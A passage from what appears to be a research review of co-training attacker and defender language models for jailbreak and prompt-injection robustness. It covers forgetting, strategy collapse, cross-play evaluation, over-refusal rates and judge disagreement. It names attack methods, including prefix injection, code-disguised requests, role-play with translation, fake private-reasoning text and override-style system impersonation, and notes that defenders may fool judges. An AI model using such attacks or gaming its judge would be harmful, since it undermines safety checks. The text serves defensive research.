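| No replay | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| No reward for variety | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best, succeeding nearly twice as often as the newest. If the defender had kept what it learned, we would expect the oldest attacks to succeed less often than the newest, because the defender had the most time to learn from them and the attacker wrote them against a less experienced opponent. This was the case in the other two runs, though the difference was small.

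This is good evidence of forgetting, but not proof, because the table gives only the final success rates. A final rate of 24.5% could mean that the defender relapsed after cutting the rate to, say, 5%, or that the rate never fell below 24.5%. Testing the same attacks against the intermediate checkpoints would show which happened. Yu and colleagues also do not report *F* for these runs. Every stored attack had succeeded at least once, so the average starting rate was probably well above 24.5%, in which case *F* would be negative even without replay.

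Yu and colleagues tested one training run per configuration, and each run produced its own attacks, so the defenders in different rows did not face identical prompts. When they trained the full system with three random seeds, its ASR on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks, had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. A gap of 17 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, although the run without replay may vary more. The ASR levels are less reliable than the gap. The default judge also supplied the training reward, and the full system's ASR on WildJailbreak was 25.7% when scored by two independent judges, compared with 6.8% when scored by the default judge.

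An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this forgetting. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 16.0% against the defender trained without replay and 15.0% against the one trained without the variety reward. But when each defender faced early attacks from its own run, the one trained without replay let through more than twice as many.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* uses forgetting to explain its training curves, but does not test that explanation by running old attacks again. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards swing around 0.5 and mirror each other almost exactly, which the paper attributes to "a cycle of catastrophic forgetting". But the two rewards for an exchange add up to 1 by definition, so the curves would mirror each other whether or not the defender forgot anything. The swings could come from forgetting, but two evenly matched roles with noisy scores could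 also produce them. The paper also shows early failures disappearing from its store of hard cases during training. The system deletes an attack from the store once the defender handles it well enough on a retest, so the store would not show a later relapse.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid forgetting altogether by retraining the original defender on the stored successful attacks after each round, instead of continuing from the latest version. This way, later updates cannot overwrite earlier ones. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a code-completion task, succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original defender and never against the defenders from rounds one and two. None of the other five known attack types they tested became effective again in the second round. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what would have happened if the same defender had been trained continuously,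 as in most co-training systems.

Two other jailbreak systems provide evidence against forgetting. *DARWIN* (2026) trains an attacker together with a guard, a separate model that flags unsafe content, and finds that later guards resist earlier attackers better than earlier guards did. *RvB* (2026) hardens a guardrail over four rounds, and each newer version does better against the attacks from every round, including the first. RvB's guardrail started by blocking none of the attacks and reached 45% in the last round, so it never had much protection to lose. Both results are also averages over many attacks, which can hide forgetting. If a new guard blocks 30 first-round attacks that its predecessor missed but lets through 10 that its predecessor blocked, its average still improves. Even so, the results are evidence that forgetting does not outweigh progress in every system.

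An attacker can deliberately erode a model's refusals by training it further. In an experiment in *MetaDefense* (2025), an attacker fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and then used prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the answer should begin. The ASR was 41.4% after 20 passes through the fine-tuning data and 74.3% after 100. Over the same period, it rose by 5 to 20 points with each of five other published defences, and stayed below 2.5% with MetaDefense's own method. But this attacker fine-tuned the model to break it, whereas co-training rewards the defender for refusing harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how often defensive updates remove refusals by accident.

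### Why an attacker with few strategies can make forgetting worse

Yu and colleagues argue that strategy collapse and forgetting reinforce each other. DACE sorts attacks into ten styles, including slang, misspellings and role-play. If the attacker uses all ten equally, the defender gets about 96 training examples of each per turn. If the attacker uses only two, the defender gets 480 examples of each and no training on the other eight.

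The risk of forgetting is greatest when the attacker uses few strategies at any one time but changes them over the run. An attacker that keeps to the same two styles gives the defender constant practice against them, and its old attacks look much like its new ones. This may partly explain why old attacks succeeded only 2 to 4 points more often in Yu and colleagues' run without the variety reward. That attacker's stored successes covered only about 35% of the 120 combinations of style and harmful topic, compared with 100% in the full system. Replay was also active in that run. Because the stored attacks came from the same narrow range, the test could not detect forgetting of attacks outside it.

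A varied attacker did not prevent forgetting either. In the run without replay, the stored attacks covered 96% of the combinations of style and topic by step 200 and 99% by step 300, yet old attacks succeeded more often in that run than in any other. So the defender can apparently become vulnerable again to particular attacks even while the attacker keeps using the same broad style and topic. A single combination, such as role-play about fraud, includes very different prompts, and practice against some of them may not protect against the rest.

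Yu and colleagues did not run this test on a system with neither replay nor the variety reward. A narrow, shifting attacker should do the most damage to such a system, so their claim that the two problems reinforce each other is plausible but untested.

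## Why can the win rate against the co-trained attacker mislead?

The matched ASR, the success rate of the current attacker against the current defender, is the easiest metric to track during co-training because the judge already scores every exchange. But both models change, so a low value can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker is weak.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller described this problem in 1995 while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. A pursuer's score against the evaders of its own generation can stay flat while both sides improve or while both get worse. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Cliff and Miller's remedy was to save the best individual of every generation and test it after the run against opponents from earlier generations. Researchers can do the same with language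 model checkpoints, using a cross-play table that gives the ASR of every saved attacker against every saved defender.

### Three runs with the same matched ASR

The numbers in the three tables below are invented. Each run has three attacker checkpoints, A1 to A3, and three defender checkpoints, D1 to D3. The matched ASRs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and are always 5%.

In the first run, both sides improve:

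| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| A2 | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| A3 | 30% | 12% | 5% |

In A1's row, the attacker succeeds less often against each later defender, so the defenders have become better at stopping it. In D1's column, A3 succeeds six times as often as A1, so the attacker has improved too. The matched ASR stays at 5% because the two gains cancel out.

In the second run, both sides get worse:

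| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| A2 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| A3 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The oldest attacker now succeeds 30% of the time against the newest defender. This can happen if the attacker in training stops getting useful feedback. Cartlidge and Bullock describe "disengagement", in which one side gets so far ahead that all the other side's members lose, so selection can't favor the better ones. The group-based update has the same weakness. If each of four rewrites succeeds 4% of the time, about 85% of groups contain no success. Smaller reward terms, such as one for using the right output format, may then shape the attacker more than the contest does. Meanwhile, the defender faces only weak attacks, and the harmless requests in its training keep pushing it to answer more.

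In the third run, the two sides go round in a circle:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| A2 | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| A3 | 20% | 60% | 5% |

A2 exploits a weakness in D1, which D2 fixes. A3 then exploits a weakness in D2, which D3 fixes. But D3 is highly vulnerable to A1, so the attacker can return to A1's strategy. Every row and column averages about 28%, so no checkpoint on either side is better overall than any other.

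When the two sides train in turns, developers can get an early hint by recording the ASR after the attacker's turn as well as after the defender's. The ASRs after the attacker's turn are in the cells just below the diagonal, and they are 15% and 12% in the first run, 2% and 2% in the second, and 60% and 60% in the third. It is a clear warning if an attacker does worse against a defender after training on it. A jump in the ASR is harder to interpret, because the attacker finds something new both when it is improving and when it is cycling. The top right corner, which shows A1's ASR against D3, distinguishes these two cases. It is 1% in the first run and 60% in the third.

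Over-refusal would also produce falling rows like those in the first table, so researchers need to test each defender checkpoint on harmless requests too.

### Cross-play tables from real runs

Real tables rarely show such clear patterns. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots of how evolved programs and robots performed against their opponents' ancestors. Eight showed smooth progress and four showed none. The other ten were irregular patchworks that they call "tartan", and none had the regular diagonal bands that a perfect cycle would produce.

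Some researchers had taken tartan patterns in cross-play plots as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving populations of rock-paper-scissors players, which are bound to cycle. In the simplest version, the players completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands. Irregular cycles and random drift both produced a tartan pattern, so a patchy cross-play table does not prove cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend looking at the strategies themselves, for example by marking each generation in which the best player mostly chose rock. For jailbreaks, this would mean labelling each checkpoint's attacks by style and checking whether old styles come back.

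Yu and colleagues made a cross-play table for DACE, using 320 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. As in the first invented table, later attackers did better against any given defender, and later defenders did better against any given attacker. The matched ASR stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%, and no attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a defender from a later round.

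These percentages correspond to very few successes, between 5 and 11 requests on the diagonal and at most 6 for old attackers against newer defenders. A difference of two or three requests between neighbouring cells could easily be chance. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing, and a cycle like the one in the third table would have been obvious. After training, the defender answered 94.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal. This is the same share as before training, so the defender did not achieve these results by refusing everything.

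The cross-play table is weaker evidence about forgetting than the same team's test with stored attacks. Every stored attack had succeeded before, but for the table the old attackers wrote new attacks, many of which would have failed against any defender.

Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test for direct prompt injection. Later attacker checkpoints were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender checkpoint they faced. So in this case the attacker was improving, not just adapting to its current opponent.

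Wen and colleagues also made a cross-play table for their jailbreak system, MAGIC. Their attacker improved early in training, then struggled more and more to find better attacks. They took this as a sign that the game had reached a stable equilibrium. But an attacker that had stopped learning or begun to get worse would stall in the same way.

### An attacker weaker than an untrained model

Yu and colleagues tested this possibility by running attackers from MAGIC and DACE on models that neither system had trained. Each attacker rewrote the same 600 harmful requests. The judge was GPT-4o, which had not supplied rewards in training. The second column below averages the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models.

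| Attacker | Four unseen models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.46% | 10.50% | 10.33% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88% | 7.67% | 4.00% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46% | 15.00% | 4.50% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71% | 16.33% | 5.33% |

At step 300, the MAGIC attacker beat its own defender only 3.83% of the time. An untrained model succeeded nearly three times as often against the same defender, and DACE's attacker more than four times as often, so the 3.83% figure alone overstates the defender's robustness.

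The attacker had become weak in general. Its average on the four unseen models fell by two thirds between steps 150 and 300, and by the end it did worse than the untrained model on all of them. If both figures in the MAGIC column are for the same finished defender, as the layout implies, the attacker also got worse against its own partner, from 7.67% to 3.83%, so it had not given up general strength to specialise in that partner. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to strategy collapse. In the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacks covered 46% of the 120 combinations of style and topic, compared with 88% for DACE's.

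MAGIC's defender is still much more robust than an ordinary model. The untrained attacker succeeded against it 10.50% of the time, compared with 25% to 47% against the unseen models. The low matched ASR came partly from a better defence and partly from a worse attacker, which we can see only by checking the other rows and columns.

DACE's attacker did not collapse. It succeeded 67.71% of the time on the unseen models but only 5.33% of the time against its own defender. Yu and colleagues conclude that the low matched ASR reflects a strong defence rather than a weak attacker. The results partly support this conclusion, since the attacker's success on the unseen models shows that it is clearly capable, and every attacker in the table did much worse against DACE's defender than against those models.

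However, the untrained model succeeded against DACE's defender on 62 requests (10.33%), while the attacker that had trained against that defender succeeded on 32 (5.33%). The gap is too large for the choice of requests to explain, but it comes from a single training run. The untrained model did about as well (9.67%) with DACE's attacker instructions instead of MAGIC's. So although DACE's attacker is strong in general, it was not the strongest opponent for this defender, and its 5.33% success rate understates how often the defender can fail.

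It is unclear why the untrained model did better. The defender may have learned to recognise the style of trained attackers more than the harm in the requests. The test may also have put DACE's attacker at a disadvantage, because Yu and colleagues gave every attacker in the table MAGIC's instructions, and DACE's attacker had trained with different ones. Or the untrained model may have softened some requests as it rewrote them, in which case the count would overstate the harm in the defender's answers.

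The matched ASR can also rank defenders wrongly. By that measure, MAGIC's defender (3.83%) looks better than DACE's (5.33%), but against the untrained attacker they are nearly equal, with 63 and 62 failures. Against the most successful attacker each faced, DACE's defender looks better, at 10.33% compared with 16.33%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because MAGIC's defender faced DACE's strong attacker, while the only trained attacker DACE's defender faced besides its own was MAGIC's.

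### Choosing the opponents for a test

Simione and Nolfi (2019) say that a coevolving player makes local progress when it gets better against its current opponents, historical progress when it gets better against past ones, and global progress when it gets better against new ones. They report that earlier competitive experiments had not shown long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was cycling.

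A good cross-play table shows historical progress but does not guarantee global progress. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, cite another result from Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey robots. Robots that trained against past champions as well as the current one got better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, yet in some conditions they lost to robots that had trained only against the current champion. Miconi and Channon therefore test their creatures against opponents from other runs. The DACE table above does the same for jailbreaks, because it tests one system's attacker against the other system's defender.

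The possible tests form a ladder, from the least demanding to the most:

| Attacker in the test | What a high ASR reveals | What a low ASR leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: the current training partner | The defender cannot yet stop its own partner | The partner may be weak |
| Past checkpoints of the partner | Old weaknesses remain or have come back | Attacks that this run never produced may work |
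| Held-out: an attacker or method from outside the run | The defence does not carry over to unfamiliar attacks | An attacker that adapts to this defender may succeed |
| Fresh: an attacker trained against the finished, frozen defender | The defender has weaknesses that an adaptive attacker can find | A better attacker may find more |

A high ASR at any level shows that the defender can fail, because one successful attacker is enough. A low ASR is stronger evidence of robustness the further down the table it appears. In the DACE experiment, the untrained model was a held-out attacker for both defenders, and DACE's attacker was held out for MAGIC's defender. None of the attackers was fresh, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by training against either finished defender.

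The harder tests also take more computation. A cross-play table with ten checkpoints on each side and 320 requests needs 32,000 attacks and 32,000 answers. Miconi and Channon had 500 generations and tested roughly every tenth one, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. Testing fewer checkpoints still shows long-term trends, but it can miss a brief lapse between two of them. Testing against a fresh attacker requires a new training run.

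Tests on the old checkpoints are useful even when a developer can train a fresh attacker. A fresh attacker can find a weakness, but only these tests can show whether the defender forgot a defence or never learned it.

### Exploitability

What a developer would really like to know is the defender's exploitability, which here means the ASR of the best possible attacker. For a fixed defender *D*,

$$E(D) = \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(A, D)$$

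where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted attackers. The definition of that set matters. It should specify, for example, how many attempts an attacker gets and whether it can see the defender's weights. (Game theorists often subtract the success rate at equilibrium, but for jailbreaks nobody knows what that is.)

We can work this out exactly for the three-attack game, but with free text there are far too many possible attacks to check. Any particular attacker *A* still gives a lower bound, because

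$$\mathrm{ASR}(A, D) \le E(D)$$

The best lower bound on a defender's exploitability is the highest ASR that anyone has found against it. D3's matched ASR is 5% in all three invented cross-play tables, but its exploitability is at least 5% in the first, 30% in the second and 60% in the third.

A fresh attacker usually gives a better lower bound on exploitability than a training partner, because it can spend its whole training on a fixed defender. But the true exploitability may still be higher. Training may converge on a fairly good kind of attack without finding a better one, or it may start from a model that almost never generates the right attack. If a certain cipher always works but the fresh attacker never tries it, the measured ASR may be near zero for a defender whose exploitability is 100%. To get an upper bound, researchers would need an argument that covers every permitted attacker,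 including those nobody has built.

Lower bounds are enough to test claims of equilibrium, because a pair is not at an equilibrium if any other attacker does better than the training partner. In the DACE experiment, both defenders lost more often to an untrained model than to their training partners. This is evidence against reading MAGIC's stalled attacker as a sign of equilibrium. It is not decisive, because the attackers' rewards in training also depended on harmless requests and output format, while this test counted only successful jailbreaks and used a different judge.

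### Attempt budgets and judges

A user who fails to jailbreak a model can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 5%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of twenty succeeds 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are easier to disguise than others. Yu and colleagues ran X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method, against DACE's defender with ten strategies per request. Of all the strategies, 37.5% worked, and at least one worked for 79.1% of the requests. Repeated attempts therefore more than doubled the success rate, but helped less than the formula suggests, since independent attempts would have raised it to 99%.

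Attempts succeed more often when the attacker learns from each one. In another test by the same team, DACE's attacker, limited to one rewrite per request, succeeded 1.88% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Inside AutoDAN-Turbo, a search program that keeps a library of strategies, the same attacker succeeded 15.00% of the time. On GPT-5.5 the rate rose from 3.75% to 20.94%. The requests and the judge were also the same in both conditions. Wallace and colleagues found that in direct prompt injection, an attacker that revised its attack after each reply did better than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

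A small budget can also hide the difference between a weak attacker and a strong one. With a single rewrite on Claude Opus 4.8, the ASR of DACE's attacker was 1.88 points higher than the untrained model's, but inside AutoDAN-Turbo it was about 8 points higher. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its attempt budget.

The choice of judge can change the result just as much. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to the same 320 HarmBench requests when no attacker rewrote them. Qwen3Guard is the safety classifier that supplied the training rewards for MAGIC and DACE.

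| Defender | Unsafe according to Qwen3Guard | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 25.0% | 25.62% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.38% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.44% |
| DACE | 0.9% | 12.19% |

The two judges agreed almost perfectly before training and disagreed widely afterwards. They still put the three methods in the same order.

One possible explanation is that the defenders learned to write harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misclassifies as safe. Yu and colleagues prefer another, that GPT-4o grades answers on a five-point scale and so detects partial help that a simple classifier labels safe. They also trained a DACE defender with a different classifier, WildGuard, as the judge. When Qwen3Guard scored that defender on the WildJailbreak benchmark, its ASR was 7.4%, almost the same as the 6.8% for the defender trained with Qwen3Guard. If exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes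 were the main cause of the low scores, the WildGuard-trained defender should have had a much higher ASR. This favours the second explanation, though the two classifiers may well miss some of the same harmful answers.

DACE's cross-play table probably has the same problem. Yu and colleagues name no separate judge for it, so its matched ASRs of 1.56% to 3.44% presumably come from Qwen3Guard. GPT-4o might well have given higher figures. Comparisons within the table are safer because one judge scored every cell. The gap between those figures and the 5.33% from the transfer test doesn't show that the attacker improved, because the requests and the attacker's instructions also changed.

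## What have recorded training runs shown?

A co-training run can make lasting progress, go round in circles or collapse onto a few attacks. It can also stall, which happens when one side stops giving the other anything to learn from although weaknesses remain. Besides DACE, six systems have published records that help to tell these outcomes apart:

| System | Kind of attack | Models | How the two sides update |
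|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | Jailbreak | One model in both roles, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Both roles at once, for 200 steps |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Jailbreak | Two separate models | In turns of 15 steps |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Jailbreak | Two separate models, 7 or 8 billion parameters each | Both at once, for up to 1,000 steps |
| AdvGRPO (*Learning to Attack and Defend*) | Jailbreak | Attacker with 7 or 14 billion parameters, defender with 7 billion | In turns of 10 steps |
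| Lifelong Safety Alignment (Wang and colleagues) | Jailbreak | Two separate models | Two long rounds, with the defender starting afresh in each |
| GPT-Red, controlled runs (Wallace and colleagues) | Direct prompt injection | An internal attacker trained to be helpful without refusing, and a smaller GPT-5-series defender | Both at once |

### A defender that overtakes its attacker

Averaged over three runs, the defender in Self-RedTeam did badly at first and then improved steadily, while the attacker's success rate fell. Liu and colleagues also trained two controls in which only one side learned. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate throughout. A defender trained on a fixed set of prompts soon produced almost no harmful answers to them, and its training scores were better than those of the self-play defender.

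The order was different on outside benchmarks. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for defenders trained on fixed prompts and defenders trained by self-play. Both also had some supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, which keeps their everyday answers good. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
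|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Self-play gave the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak for all five models, but on DAN it made almost no difference for four of them. One likely reason is that the training seeds were WildJailbreak's plain requests, while the test used its disguised ones. An attacker that spends 200 steps disguising the plain requests may well produce prompts similar to those in the test.

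The control is also weaker than it sounds, because its defender probably never practised on disguised requests. According to the description of the training data, the fixed prompts were the plain requests themselves. The comparison is good evidence that practice on disguised requests helps, but it doesn't show whether the attacker also has to keep learning. Testing that would require a control in which a frozen attacker disguises the requests.

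### What a learning attacker adds

Three of the systems have such a control, and their results don't agree.

In AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two it picked. For a harmful seed, the attacker's winning version is the one whose picked answer complied more, so the attacker gets no credit for succeeding only against the defender's worse answer.

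Each side then learns from pairs of winners and losers. For an attack $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the defender makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with the reference copy.

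Making the judge choose also keeps the attacker and defender learning when one of them wins almost every time. Under the group-based update, the defender learns nothing from two equally safe answers, and the attacker learns nothing from two failed attacks. With a forced choice, the judge still picks the answer that was the better refusal or came closer to complying, though its choice is noise if the two are equally good.

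Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that learned only to write in the required format. The defender's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak was 69.6% before training, 16.6% after training against this attacker, and 8.5% after training against one that learned to attack. On DAN, the ASR was 15.0% with the format-only attacker and 10.3% with the learning attacker. On HarmBench, the two were nearly equal, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Most of the improvement on WildJailbreak therefore came without an attacker that learned to attack, although training against one roughly halved the remaining ASR.

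MAGIC's result goes the other way, at least on ASR. Wen and colleagues compared the full system with several reduced versions, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
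| Ordinary model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full system | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full system's defender has the highest ASR of the four trained defenders. It also refuses far fewer harmless requests than most of the others, and Wen and colleagues argue that it has the best overall balance. Their view is reasonable, because the defender trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that were written to look suspicious. MAGIC's attacker is rewarded both when harmless requests are refused and when harmful ones are answered, so a better attacker gives the defender practice at handling both. But the table doesn't support the simpler claim that a learning attacker makes the defender harder to jailbreak. MAGIC's attacker grew weaker in the second half of training, as the earlier comparison with DACE's attacker showed, which may partly explain the defender's higher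 ASR.

For direct prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues compared a learning attacker with two frozen ones, one of which could test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. Of the three results, this one is the clearest and has the most informative training curve.

### The dips in GPT-Red's curve

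In GPT-Red's controlled runs, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rises, dips and recovers. Wallace and colleagues call this pattern healthy, explaining that each dip comes when the defender patches against a strategy, after which the attacker moves on to a new one.

A cycle could equally well produce the dips. In the three-attack game, the ASR alternates between 60% and 5% forever, and each drop also comes when the defender patches the attack in use. The curve looks the same whether the attacker's next strategy is new or one it used a thousand steps earlier.

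In the same experiments, the defender's average robustness on held-out tests rose, with only small reversals. It would have stayed flat in the three-attack game, where the defender loses an old guard each time it gains a new one. A test with equal numbers of role-play, encoding and foreign-language attacks therefore gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.7% in that game, whichever attack the defender is guarding against.

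The second result is that later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender checkpoint. An attacker that had only rotated its strategies would do better against some defenders and worse against others. In the three-attack game, each attack succeeds 41.7% of the time on average across the three guards, so none is better overall.

Together, these findings rule out a pure cycle. A smaller amount of cycling could still occur alongside real progress, because the average over many held-out tests can rise while one particular defence weakens. The result about attackers is also little evidence of whether the defender forgets, since an attacker can improve against every defender while the newest defender loses resistance to some attack from early in the run.

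The order in which attacks appeared is further evidence of progress. Early in training, the attacker mostly pretended to be the system, with text claiming to override earlier instructions. Wallace and colleagues found that more complex attacks emerged only later, such as fake reasoning written in the style of the defender's private thoughts, which the defender then treated as its own. They don't report the simple attacks coming back, but they describe these observations as qualitative and give no counts over time.

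These results all concern direct prompt injection. A jailbreak attacker is scored by a judge that makes mistakes, so it might take longer to find new strategies, or it might find ways to fool the judge instead.

### Strategy collapse

An attacker can narrow to one strategy without any of its other strategies having failed. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common at first, and that one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the probability of an attack by $e^{\eta r}$, where *r* is its success rate and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. After *T* updates, the ratio between the two probabilities is

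$$\frac{p_T}{q_T} = e^{\eta T (0.6 - 0.5)}$$

With a step size of 0.1, the better attack makes up 88% of attempts after 200 updates and over 99% after 500. The other attack still works half the time, but the attacker hardly ever uses it.

Unlike a fixed defender, one that learns can stop this. Once it blocks the favourite attack more than half the time, the difference in the exponent changes sign and the other attack becomes more common.

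Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks from the end of each training run to one of 35 known jailbreak tactics. When only the attacker learned, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting. In self-play, the most common tactic was softening the wording of the request, which accounted for only 29.8% of attacks.

They measure how evenly the attacks are divided among tactics by the entropy *H* of the distribution. The quantity $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. It was 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone and 4.6 for the one in self-play. The self-play attacker was still fairly narrow, since five of the 35 tactics accounted for 99% of its attacks.

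The attacker that trained alone also scored partly by changing the request, since only about 60% of its rewrites kept the intent of the seed by the end. GPT-Red's developers also tried training only the attacker and found that such attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against others and were more likely to collapse.

But co-training doesn't always prevent collapse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained both sides, and the attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. In preliminary runs, Wallace and colleagues often saw the same when the attacker faced a single learning defender, which is one reason they later used many.

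The usual remedies for collapse did little for AdvGRPO. An entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for less predictable word choices, slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune. Another method kept word-level entropy stable, but the attacker kept using its dominant strategy. A model can word the same kind of story in thousands of ways, so variety in wording doesn't guarantee variety in strategy. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore proposes rewarding new strategies directly, much as DACE does.

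Collapse may also limit what the defender learns. AdvGRPO's best defender cut the ASR from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, another set of jailbreaks, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that narrow training attacks may explain the smaller drop on DAN, since DAN prompts are unlike the ones its attacker wrote. This is plausible, but the study has no run with a varied attacker for comparison.

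Some evidence suggests that attackers also combine tricks in ways they weren't taught. Wen and colleagues describe a case where MAGIC's attacker turned a request for a conspiracy article into a role-play, then translated the whole prompt into French. Its worked examples had included both tricks, but not together. A few chosen examples can't show how common such combinations were, and MAGIC's attacks became less varied overall by the end of training.

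### Stalling and instability

An attacker that is too weak can stall training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly all the defender's answers then earn the same high reward, which leaves it little to learn from. AdvGRPO avoids this by first training the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, then training the attacker and defender against each other.

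With this preparation, both sides' rewards fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. The study also tested what happens without it, using three random seeds and 300 steps for each version:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No preparation for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

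The figures are the average ASR and the standard deviation across seeds. Without preparation, the ASR was higher on all three benchmarks, and on WildJailbreak it varied greatly between seeds. With only three seeds, a 10-point gap there could easily be due to chance. The variation may mean that an unprepared attacker catches up only sometimes.

Training against a larger attacker also seemed to help. The defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker had an ASR of 21.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 31.7% for one trained against an attacker half the size. But it also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8% compared with 95.6%), so some of the gain came from refusing more.

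Other runs became unstable. Paulus and colleagues first tried the group-based update, with a judge that gave each answer a score. Rewards swung widely, and the defender's results on validation prompts became erratic and then declined. Their remedy was to use comparisons instead of scores, and to let slowly changing copies of the two models write the text for training. The weights of each copy are a running average of the model's recent weights. They then removed each part of the remedy in turn:

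| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Group-based update | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Both parts of the remedy mattered more than whether the attacker was learning. The results also suggest that the group-based update was not the main problem. On WildJailbreak, the version that used it did better than either version missing half of the remedy, although it did worst on DAN. Paulus and colleagues say better settings or rewards might make the update work.

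*Learning to Attack and Defend* trained its models successfully with AdvGRPO and reports that every version it tried was stable. However, it may not mean the same thing by "stable" as the AdvGame study. The evidence for AdvGRPO's stability is that the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, while AdvGame's problems appeared mainly in the defender's overall reward. AdvGRPO also updates only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much either model can change.

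The success of averaged copies in reducing AdvGame's swings is not evidence that the models were cycling. Averaging also settles the simple games described earlier, but in the *xy* game, training against a lagging average of the opponent would make the spiral widen faster, because each side would be responding to where the other used to be. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its latest text overfits to its own recent changes, and that averaging smooths these out.

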